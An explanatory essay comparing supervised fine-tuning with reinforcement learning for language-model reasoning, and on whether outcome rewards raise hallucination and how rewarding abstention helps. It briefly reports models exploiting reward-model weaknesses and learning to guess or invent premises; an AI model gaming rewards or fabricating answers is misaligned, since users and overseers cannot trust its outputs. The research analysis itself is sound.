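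To check whether the human reasoning was necessary, the team gave the model only the correct final answer and had it write a solution leading to it. Training on those solutions lowered performance. The comparison is imperfect because that run used the ordinary SFT loss, but it suggests that hard problems require the human argument as well as the answer. Other methods also use human solutions without imitating them. *POPE* (2026) puts the beginning of a human solution in the prompt during RL, and in *InT* (2026) the model uses one to find and correct a faulty step in its own attempt.

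Model-written solutions also depend indirectly on human ones. The models that write them learned mathematics in pretraining, largely from text by people, and ReST-EM's prompts still included a few worked examples. Whether a human-written solution is a good target also depends on the starting model. GPT-3 in 2021 had far less mathematical skill to lose than Qwen3-14B. Training on a two-line human proof may improve a weak model but harm one that already works in a better way.

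## What does learning from outcome rewards change?

Training on outcome rewards doesn't use written solutions, so it doesn't matter whether the writer left too much out. The model learns from text it wrote itself, and training makes its successful attempts more likely and its failed ones less likely. The model also tends to stay closer to the starting model than it would with SFT. Any of these three differences could explain why RL often does better, but they are hard to separate because an ordinary RL run changes them all at once.

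### Errors that build up

A model that gets one token in a thousand wrong and never recovers writes a 1,000-token solution without an error only 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Error-free written solutions don't teach it to recover. If every solution to Ana's problem says "4 × 3 = 12", the model is never trained on what to write after "4 × 3 = 13". In RL it will sometimes write 13 itself. Attempts in which it then corrects the error tend to end in the right answer, so training makes such corrections more likely.

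This is the classic argument against behaviour cloning. In the older analysis, the reward lost to errors can grow with the square of the solution's length, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) answers part of the argument by showing that imitation with log loss, the kind of loss SFT uses, can avoid this growth when the total reward is bounded. The total reward is bounded in mathematics, since a solution can only fail once.

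This is because the loss summed over a solution already includes the accumulated risk of error. In the example above, an error rate of 0.1% adds 0.001 to the loss at each token and 1.0 over the whole 1,000-token solution, so the chance of writing it without an error is e^−1.0, or 37%. If training reduced the avoidable part of the summed loss to 0.1, the model would write 90% of its solutions without an error, whatever their length. For a 5,000-token trace, though, that means only one error in 50,000 tokens. In theory, imitation can succeed with enough good data, but that doesn't mean a particular training set is good enough.

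*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on why RL helps in fine-tuning, gives a different reason to doubt that recovery from errors explains much of the benefit. A language model can't delete its tokens, so it can't take back a mistake. This argument seems too strict for reasoning models, which can write "Wait" and correct themselves. Imitation can also teach this habit if the solutions include corrections. But those corrections are of the author's mistakes, so imitation can't give the model practice at correcting its own.

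### Pushing down wrong answers

Suppose the eight attempts at Ana's problem reflect the model's true probabilities, 37.5% for 12, 25% each for 8 and 17, and 12.5% for 32, and an update halves the odds of answering 12. The other answers share the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the correct answer, 8, rises from 25% to 31%. The wrong answer 17 also rises to 31%, until the model samples it and training lowers its probability too. Lowering the probability of mistakes therefore makes solutions the model hasn't tried yet more likely, whereas raising the probability of one successful solution makes everything else less likely.

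*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tests whether this matters in practice by comparing four training methods on chemistry questions. The methods differ in who writes the answers and in whether training uses the wrong ones.

| | Model's own attempts | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce is SFT on the model's own correct attempts, with new attempts sampled as the model changes. It behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The two methods that used the model's own attempts reached higher accuracy on the chemistry questions and did less damage to other abilities. Using wrong answers in training made little difference. The comparison covers only one task and one model with three billion parameters, but it suggests that the source of the text matters more than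 the penalty for mistakes.

### Staying close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* mainly studies forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying the settings, and compared the best results each method achieved. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and a programming test. These scores barely changed as RL improved the new skill, but they fell as SFT improved it. The drop was worst in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss.

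The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict the loss whatever the training method, and found it in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task:

KL = average over the starting model's answers of log [P(answer | starting model) / P(answer | trained model)]

The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one is zero if training changed nothing, and large if answers the starting model used to give have become improbable. In a toy task built to study this, a small network is shown a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 2 and 8 also count as correct, so there are many ways to get a perfect score. KL divergence predicted forgetting in the toy task with an R² of 0.96, compared with at most 0.58 for measures of how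 far the parameters had moved. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

Suppose the starting model solves a problem correctly in wording A 20% of the time, correctly in wording B 5% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Its correct attempts are then 80% A and 20% B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this mixture is closer to the starting model than any other that is always correct. Its divergence from the starting model is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. Training on solutions that all use wording B also leads to perfect accuracy, but at a divergence of −ln 0.05, or 3.00. RL moves the model towards the closer mixture because it can only reinforce what the model already writes, while SFT moves it towards whatever wording the training solutions use.

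The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the law, averaged over the trained model's answers. This slightly weakens the link between theory and experiment, though in the toy setting the reversed measure predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

With better training text, SFT causes no more forgetting than RL. In the toy task, the team could calculate which set of correct labels was closest to the starting network, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL. Training therefore protects old abilities when its target is close to the starting model, and RL is a convenient way to find such a target. Kaplan and colleagues reached a compatible result for factual knowledge. They found that penalising changes to the model's probabilities protected old knowledge better than limiting changes to its parameters.

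Under the law, SFT need not cause forgetting. Ren and colleagues saw instruction-following recover and then improve slightly over eight epochs of SFT on mathematics traces. But they began with base models, which have less instruction-following ability to lose.

### What can sampling add?

It is odd that RL helps at all, since a model gains no information about the world by sampling its own attempts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes this puzzle precise for training on human preferences. Developers can train the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked, or they can first train a reward model on the same pairs and then use it to score the language model's new attempts. The paper proves that both methods have the same best solutions if the two models can express the same set of preferences and the optimisation is perfect.

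The paper's experiments trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarise posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against human-written ones. The model won 49.7% of comparisons after direct training on preference pairs, and 52.2% after a second pass over them. It won 56.1% when it learned from the best and worst of 25 fresh summaries per post, as ranked by a reward model trained on the same pairs. Both approaches used the same loss, so the fresh summaries must account for the gap.

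The paper favours the explanation that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A simple checker takes little data to learn, and the model then only has to search among ways of answering that such a checker would approve. If checking is as hard as answering, the advantage should disappear.

The gap between checking an answer and finding one is extreme in mathematics with known answers. Checking whether an answer equals 8 takes one line of code and no training data, while solving the problem takes skill. RL uses computation to turn a short answer key into full solutions within the model's ability, so nobody has to provide them. However, matching the answer key doesn't show whether a solution's steps are sound.

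### Early experiments on school problems

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), a DeepMind study on GSM8K, was one of the first careful comparisons. It counted wrong final answers separately from faulty reasoning in solutions whose final answer was right. It treated imitation of human solutions as process supervision because the target covers every step. Outcome supervision produced about as many correct final answers as process supervision, with much less labelling. But keeping faulty reasoning low required feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to give similar feedback. Most later work reports only final answers, so it can't detect faulty reasoning behind correct ones.

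Cobbe and colleagues had found that longer SFT on GSM8K raised the score with one attempt per problem but lowered it with a hundred. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) used the same dataset to study how RL affects the variety of a model's solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models on the human-written solutions and then applied several RL methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO, and expert iteration. Like ReST-EM, expert iteration repeats SFT on the model's own correct solutions, here drawn from 96 attempts per problem. Here are the results for the model with seven billion parameters.

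| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 96 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 epochs | 36% | 76% |
| SFT, 4 epochs | 41% | 72% |
| SFT, 2 epochs, then PPO | 43% | 80% |
| SFT, 4 epochs, then PPO | 44% | 77% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 80% |

Increasing SFT from two epochs to four raised the score with one attempt by 5 points but lowered the score with 96 attempts by 4. PPO raised both scores, whether it started from the two-epoch or the four-epoch model. Havrilla and colleagues attribute the difference to RL generating new solutions throughout training, whereas SFT repeats the same few. On the training problems, the two-epoch model found an average of 3.7 different correct solutions in 96 attempts, and the four-epoch model found 2.9.

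With 96 attempts, however, PPO added only 4 points to the 76% that light SFT had already reached in two epochs. The researchers conclude that their models hardly explored beyond what they could do before RL, and mostly became more reliable at it. Expert iteration also did better than PPO although it never learns from a wrong attempt. This is further evidence that training the model away from wrong attempts isn't essential, though expert iteration used about ten times as many attempts as PPO.

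When the team skipped SFT and gave the models only two worked examples in the prompt, RL raised the smaller model from 5% to 32% and the 13-billion-parameter model from 3% to 41%. For these older models, SFT alone on the human-written solutions worked better, reaching 41% and 48%. Before RL, the smaller model solved only 22% of the test problems at least once in 96 attempts, so on most problems RL had almost no correct answers to reward.

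Rewarding intermediate steps did not help. Accuracy fell slightly when the reward depended on matching the steps of the reference solution, probably because this again trained the model to imitate one particular text.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A year later, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RL without any prior SFT to a much stronger base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, the version published in *Nature*) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

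The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The team avoided reward models for reasoning problems because a model trained for a long time tends to learn to exploit their weaknesses. According to the earlier preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training lasted 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later.

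The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and to 86.7% when its most frequent answer out of 16 counted. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives without being shown how. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. Some of the improvement came from doubling the length limit after 8,200 updates, when accuracy and answer length both jumped.

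Guo and colleagues say they left out human-written reasoning because it is slow to collect, carries human biases, and prevents a model that imitates it from learning to reason better than its examples or in ways that people don't. The preprint adds that human solutions often lack explicit reflection and checking. These reasons are sensible, and the experiments on human-written targets support the last one. But the team describes the choice as based on a hypothesis, and testing it would require a second run in which the same base model first learned from human reasoning. The training of R1-Zero shows that a strong base model doesn't need such reasoning at this stage, but it doesn't show that the reasoning would have done harm.

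"At this stage" matters because the base model had already been trained on a great deal of written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* says that the pretraining text contained much mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek didn't add these answers on purpose, but RL started from a model already trained on other models' explanations.

R1-Zero also had serious defects. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, because the reward didn't measure readability or language consistency. It was also poor at ordinary requests. It scored 46.6% on IFEval, while the released DeepSeek-R1, which went through further stages of SFT and RL, scored 83.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares open-ended answers with those of another model, the scores were 24.7% and 87.6%. However, R1-Zero remained ahead on some hard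 tests, with 75.8% against 71.5% on GPQA and 88.1% against 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. When the developers later added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

R1-Zero's gain could mean that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving models many attempts at each problem. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. They argued that RL had therefore made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

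Some later results fit this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved each one at least once in 64 attempts. A short RL run mostly changed the format of the answers, and longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. But GSM8K is easy for such a model, so one would expect the base model to solve these problems occasionally.

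Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of RL's changes produce the gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the RL model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions.

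| Who chooses the tokens | Solved in one attempt | Mean length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 3,248 |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | – |
| Base model, RL model's choice where they differ | 18.4% | 6,217 |
| RL model | 19.3% | 6,504 |

Replacing one token in 25 recovered nine-tenths of the gain. Starting with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered about a third on its own. The other choices couldn't be reduced to a simple rule. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't have the same effect, and neither did using the base model's own most probable token at the same positions, which gave 14.7%. The base model can evidently produce most of a solution itself, and RL taught it what to do at a few key points. But a token taken from the RL model also affects everything after it, as the doubled length shows.

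Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that RL merely sharpens what the base model already prefers. One can sharpen a model without training by sampling texts in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. On MATH-500 this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the RL model's 84.4%, and on AIME it brought no consistent gain. Sharpening makes common answers more likely even when they are wrong, because it doesn't use the reward for correctness. In Ana's problem, taking fourth powers raises the probability of the most common answer, the wrong 12, from 37.5% to 71% and cuts that of the correct 8 from 25% to 14%.

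RL made the model's answers less varied. Sixteen answers from the RL model had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the RL model alone solved 61.4%. The base model therefore retained some ability that the RL model had lost, which is part of what Yue and colleagues claimed.

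Scores that allow hundreds of attempts are weaker evidence than they look, though, because a model can guess the right answer by luck. Even on AIME, 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. A model that gives varied answers benefits more from lucky guesses than one that keeps repeating the same answers.

The claim that the base model could already produce the solutions means less as problems get longer. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in a thousand attempts on average, and a thousand attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. If RL raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 73% of single attempts, and one could say that it has learned nothing new. With ten such steps, the base model would succeed once in ten billion attempts and the trained model 35% of the time. The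 base model's success would be too rare to observe in practice, so calling it an existing ability means little. The disagreement is partly about how rare a success can be and still count as an existing ability, and tests with a few hundred attempts on problems of moderate length can't settle it.

### Problems the model never solves

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal argument that no RL method of this family can make progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. Strictly speaking, this condition never holds, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. In practice, progress depends on whether the model produces correct answers during training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

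However, success rates can change during training. Practising on easier problems may improve a skill that harder ones also need, and the model may then begin to earn rewards on the harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on easier problems first can take a model beyond what its base model can do. SFT doesn't need the model to succeed first, which is imitation's clearest advantage over RL, provided that the model can learn from the solutions.

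### A matched run that SFT won

Ren and colleagues compared SFT and RL using the same base model (Qwen3-14B), mathematics problems, batch size, length limit and number of updates. The SFT model trained on long traces from Qwen3-32B. For RL, they used two versions of GRPO, one that gave a format reward only for correct answers and one that gave it for all answers. The table shows the first version, which did better than the second on all five tests of reasoning.

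| Test | Base model | SFT on traces | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 86.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| GPQA | 44.1% | 63.3% | 51.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

SFT did better on all of these tests, by 46 points on AIME, but the results were mixed on following instructions and other general abilities. Since three of the tests lie outside mathematics, the comparison refutes the idea that RL always leads to better reasoning or transfer. It doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because the traces came from a larger model that had itself been trained with RL. The student benefited from that earlier training, which isn't counted in its own budget, while the model trained with GRPO had to find solutions by itself in the same number of updates.

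Ren and colleagues warn that total computation was unequal, and that GRPO depends heavily on the reward design and can make outputs less varied. Huan and colleagues had found that RL outperformed SFT on mathematics and other reasoning with the same base model and teacher. Their SFT run was much shorter, at about 140 updates compared with 640. Each team's ranking therefore depends partly on how well it trained the method that did worse.

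### What the two methods cost

RL takes more compute per problem than SFT because the model writes many attempts and learns from each. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to write a token and about six to learn from one. One pass of SFT over a trace therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token in the trace. GRPO with 16 attempts of the same length takes about 16 × (2 + 6) = 128, or roughly 21 times as much compute for one visit to the problem.

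But SFT usually takes several epochs and requires traces to train on. Eight epochs take 48 units. If a 32-billion-parameter teacher writes one trace per problem for a 14-billion-parameter student, that adds about 5 units, and more if it has to discard failed attempts. RL then uses about 2.4 times as much compute as SFT if it visits each problem once, and about 20 times as much if it also visits each problem eight times. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher. They also understate RL's disadvantage, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training on finished text.

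The number of attempts is a poor measure of how long training takes, for the same reason. In the GSM8K experiments of Havrilla and colleagues, PPO needed about 60,000 attempts after SFT and expert iteration needed roughly ten times as many, yet each took about a day. PPO needed so much memory that it generated attempts more slowly and learned from them in smaller batches.

One recent experiment did compare RL and SFT with equal computation, but it didn't use a language model. In *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), Chu, Shi and colleagues trained a small network that reads and writes word problems as images. It solved 23.7% of them at first. GRPO raised this to 84.6%, while SFT with the same computation reached at most 39.0%. RL can therefore be worth the computation when there is no stronger teacher to copy, but a network with 130 million parameters, built from scratch for a narrow set of tasks,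 may learn differently from a large pretrained one.

RL needs problems with answers that a program can check, while SFT needs whole solutions. In mathematics and programming, such answers are much easier to obtain than solutions. An essay or a piece of advice may have no answer to check, so DeepSeek used human-written examples for such tasks and reward models for general requests. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because with longer use the model began to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

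### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison of SFT and RL should start both from the same checkpoint, ideally a true base model, and use the same problems, prompts and length limits. If one method earns credit for correct formatting or gets several tries with feedback, the other should get comparable help. The learning rate and stopping point should be tuned separately for each method, on problems that aren't in the final test. Both methods should also use the same total computation, including the attempts that RL discards and the work of the teacher that wrote the SFT solutions. Matching the number of updates isn't enough, because one update can involve one solution or hundreds.

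Comparing RL with SFT on a teacher's traces changes both the training method and the source of the text. Adding a run of SFT on the model's own correct attempts would separate the two effects. If that run matches RL, the source of the text explains the difference, as it mostly did for Shenfeld and colleagues. If RL still does better, its use of wrong attempts explains the remaining gap. A further run on human-written solutions to the same problems would show how much worse the model does when humans write the text. All of these models should then be tested with changed rules, unrelated tasks and repeated attempts, with someone checking the steps as well as the answers.

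## Does reinforcement learning reduce hallucination or add to it?

Models trained with ordinary outcome rewards tend to answer more questions correctly, but they also largely stop saying "I don't know". Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether this training increases or reduces hallucination because they compared the models with different baselines.

### Why guessing pays

If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, the earlier formula for penalties gives a confidence threshold of zero for answering. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

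The earlier example of penalties used a group of eight attempts, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. GRPO made abstaining more likely when wrong answers lost a point. If right answers instead earn 1 and all other attempts earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125, and the advantages are about +2.65 for the right answer and −0.38 for each of the other seven attempts. The update then discourages abstaining as much as answering wrongly. If none of the eight attempts is right, every advantage is zero, so the update does not discourage inventing an answer. Abstaining therefore becomes less likely whenever another attempt at the question succeeds, and never becomes more likely. The habit of answering can then spread to questions the model has no chance of getting right.

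Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in a paper with the same title as Vempala's talk, apply the argument to testing. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might still rank an abstention below a decent answer containing a false statement. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model therefore favours guessing, even without training on any of these tests. So Kalai and colleagues expect little benefit from adding more hallucination tests while the main benchmarks stay as they are.

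The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula, t/(1 − t) for a threshold t, gives 3.) With the threshold stated, a single model can do well at every level of caution. Without it, which model scores best depends on the penalty, since a larger penalty favours models that decline to answer more often.

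Models also hallucinate before RL begins. In the same paper, Vempala and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof about grading concerns the best-scoring behaviour. It doesn't show how close a real training run comes to it.

### Right answers with invented steps

An outcome reward can also reinforce false statements that lead to a correct answer. Asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, a model might write that the Danube is 2,100 kilometres long and the Rhine 1,600, so the answer is yes. The correct answer earns the full reward, but both lengths are wrong (they are roughly 2,850 and 1,230 kilometres), and the update makes the model more likely to repeat them. On yes-or-no questions, invented facts lead to the right answer about half the time.

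*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "lucky" for chains that reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The early DeepMind study of school arithmetic problems also found that rewarding answers alone left more faulty reasoning behind correct results.

### The same models under different rewards

The most useful experiment compares several ways of training the same models on the same questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training them on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and testing them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages across the four tests, with the models answering from memory. Abstentions make up the share left after right and wrong answers.

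| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| RL, right or not right | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
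| RL, abstaining scored above a wrong answer | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The fourth row used rewards of +1 and −1, with abstentions counted as wrong. In GRPO, this gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

Ordinary RL produced fewer wrong answers than SFT, but more than the models gave before any training. Llama had abstained on about 15% of the questions. After RL it answered all of them, and its right answers rose by 4.6 percentage points while its wrong answers rose by 10.2. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement and miss the larger rise in wrong answers.

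The effect also depends on whether the prompt includes retrieved documents. When the researchers included them, ordinary RL lowered Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7% but still raised Qwen's from 46.5% to 50.1%. With the documents, Llama could turn many of its errors into correct answers, which outweighed the drop in its abstentions.

### Problems that have no answer

One way to test whether a model invents information is to remove something a maths problem needs. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition problems in this way. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version omits the fact that the numbers start from 1. A model trained with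 ordinary RL made up a premise to replace it, that there were 18 numbers, and answered 37. The numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 do have the right average, but so do the numbers from 1 to 69 without 7.

After PPO training on about 40,000 solvable problems with the usual outcome reward, all four models refused fewer unanswerable problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On one set of human-written word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable ones before RL and 8% after.

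Before RL, the model was answering 70% of those impossible problems, so its ability to decline them was already weak, and RL removed most of it.

### Studies of released models

Two other studies compared already released reasoning models with related models that don't reason at length. Their conclusions differ, and neither study isolates the effect of RL.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report that reasoning training sharply increases hallucination. They compared six pairs of models on TruthfulQA, on a similar Chinese test called HalluQA, and on a version of HaluEval in which the model picks the true answer from two candidates. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all three, with 45.2% against 53.0% on TruthfulQA and 51.8% against 70.6% on HaluEval. Li and Ng attribute the increase to RL in their abstract. However, R1 was trained with both SFT and RL, and four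 of the six reasoning models were distilled from R1 with no RL of their own, so most of the evidence concerns imitation.

Some of the scores are also too low to measure knowledge. The distilled Qwen model with seven billion parameters chose the true answer 11.6% of the time, although a model that knew nothing and guessed would get about 50%. Unusable or unfinished answers are a likely cause, as with the other scores far below chance. The same model scored 6.9% on TruthfulQA, whereas models trained on long traces in the matched SFT experiments described earlier scored 89% to 98%. Those experiments used other models and other judges, and a gap this large suggests that the testing procedure strongly affects the scores.

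Li and Ng also give three theoretical reasons why outcome rewards should cause hallucination. First, updates are noisy when success is rare. The variance of the update relative to its squared mean is (1 − p)/p, where p is the success rate, which gives 99 at a success rate of 1% and 1 at 50%. Second, the model has to keep trying varied answers to find rewarded ones. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always gets zero reward, so training never pushes it away from that answer. The second reason fits poorly with the finding that RL makes a model's answers less varied. The third is sound, but it explains why RL leaves an existing error in place, not why it would create a new one.

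DeepSeek reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions, but OpenAI found that its o3 model hallucinated more than the earlier o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) took up this conflict in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* and concluded that SFT followed by RL reduces hallucination, while either method alone increases it. The table gives accuracy on SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA for the models that had RL.

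| Reasoning model | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SFT, then RL* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, reasoning switched off | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | Instruction-tuned GLM-4-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| *RL only* | | | |
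| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |

All five models that had only SFT on traces also lost accuracy on average, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

These figures support a narrower claim than the conclusion. The study measured accuracy, which falls equally when a model invents an answer, abstains or runs out of space. A model that learned to abstain would therefore score lower while hallucinating less. The comparisons also differ between the groups. The Qwen3-32B row compares two ways of using the same trained model, so it shows the benefit of reasoning at length, not the effect of training. Only the last of the four SFT-then-RL models is compared with its base model, and it gained 0.6 and 2.7 points.

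The losses after RL alone are much larger. Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain them, because DeepMath-Zero's parameters had moved, on average, almost 300 times less than those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which improved. Yao and colleagues point to two faults in how the models answered. Sometimes a model repeated itself until it ran out of space, and sometimes its final answer contradicted its reasoning. In DeepMath-Zero, 14.7% of the wrong TriviaQA answers showed the first fault and 4.3% the second. Even if the model would have got all of those questions right without these faults, they would account for only about 12 of the 20 points it lost.

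They also report that RL alone and SFT alone each erase a model's internal signs of whether it knows an answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. But nine of the ten probe accuracies in their table are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. A probe that always predicted "correct" would produce those nine numbers, so the table isn't good evidence that the signs are gone.

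The paper's other measure of self-knowledge is more convincing. It takes agreement among ten answers as the model's confidence and compares that with how often the model was right. The average gap rose from 0.114 for the base model to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, but fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure accuracy and others measure abstention. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary RL raised accuracy and eliminated abstention in the same models. Those models would seem improved if tested only for accuracy, as Yao and colleagues did, but worse if tested for refusals, as Shi and colleagues did.

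An instruction-tuned model that abstains on 15% of questions can become less cautious in training, whereas a base model that already answers everything cannot. The training questions also matter. The models in the RL-only group learned almost entirely from problems with checkable answers, while a company's full training also includes ordinary requests, on which a model can practise answering plainly and stopping. That could explain why the SFT-then-RL group did better, even if the order of the two methods has no special benefit.

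### Making abstention worth something

The simplest remedy is to score abstaining above a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong one (the last row of their table). Compared with ordinary RL, this reduced Llama's wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5% and Qwen's from 70.6% to 12.9%, but accuracy also fell, by 5.7 points for Llama and 10 for Qwen. Compared with the untrained models, accuracy was only 1.1 points lower for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, the Llama model trained with this reward and given documents abstained 84.5% of the time, while after SFT or ordinary RL it answered nearly all of them falsely.

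Earlier experiments showed that SFT can also teach abstention, but here it was cruder. The researchers asked each model every training question 256 times and replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if every attempt failed. Qwen then abstained on 79% of the test questions and got fewer than 10% right. The Llama model trained this way with documents refused 91% of the problems in GSM8K, although it could solve 83% of them before. The Llama model trained with RL refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%. This may be partly because the SFT labels were fixed before training and didn't change as the model learned. Adding the same labels to the RL reward didn't help.

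The value of an abstention controls how cautious the model becomes. If abstaining earns a, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Values of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 therefore put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
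| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wrong answers fall by 7.5 points from the first row to the second, while right answers fall by about one point. From the second row to the third, wrong answers fall by only another 3.6 points, while right answers fall by 6.1.

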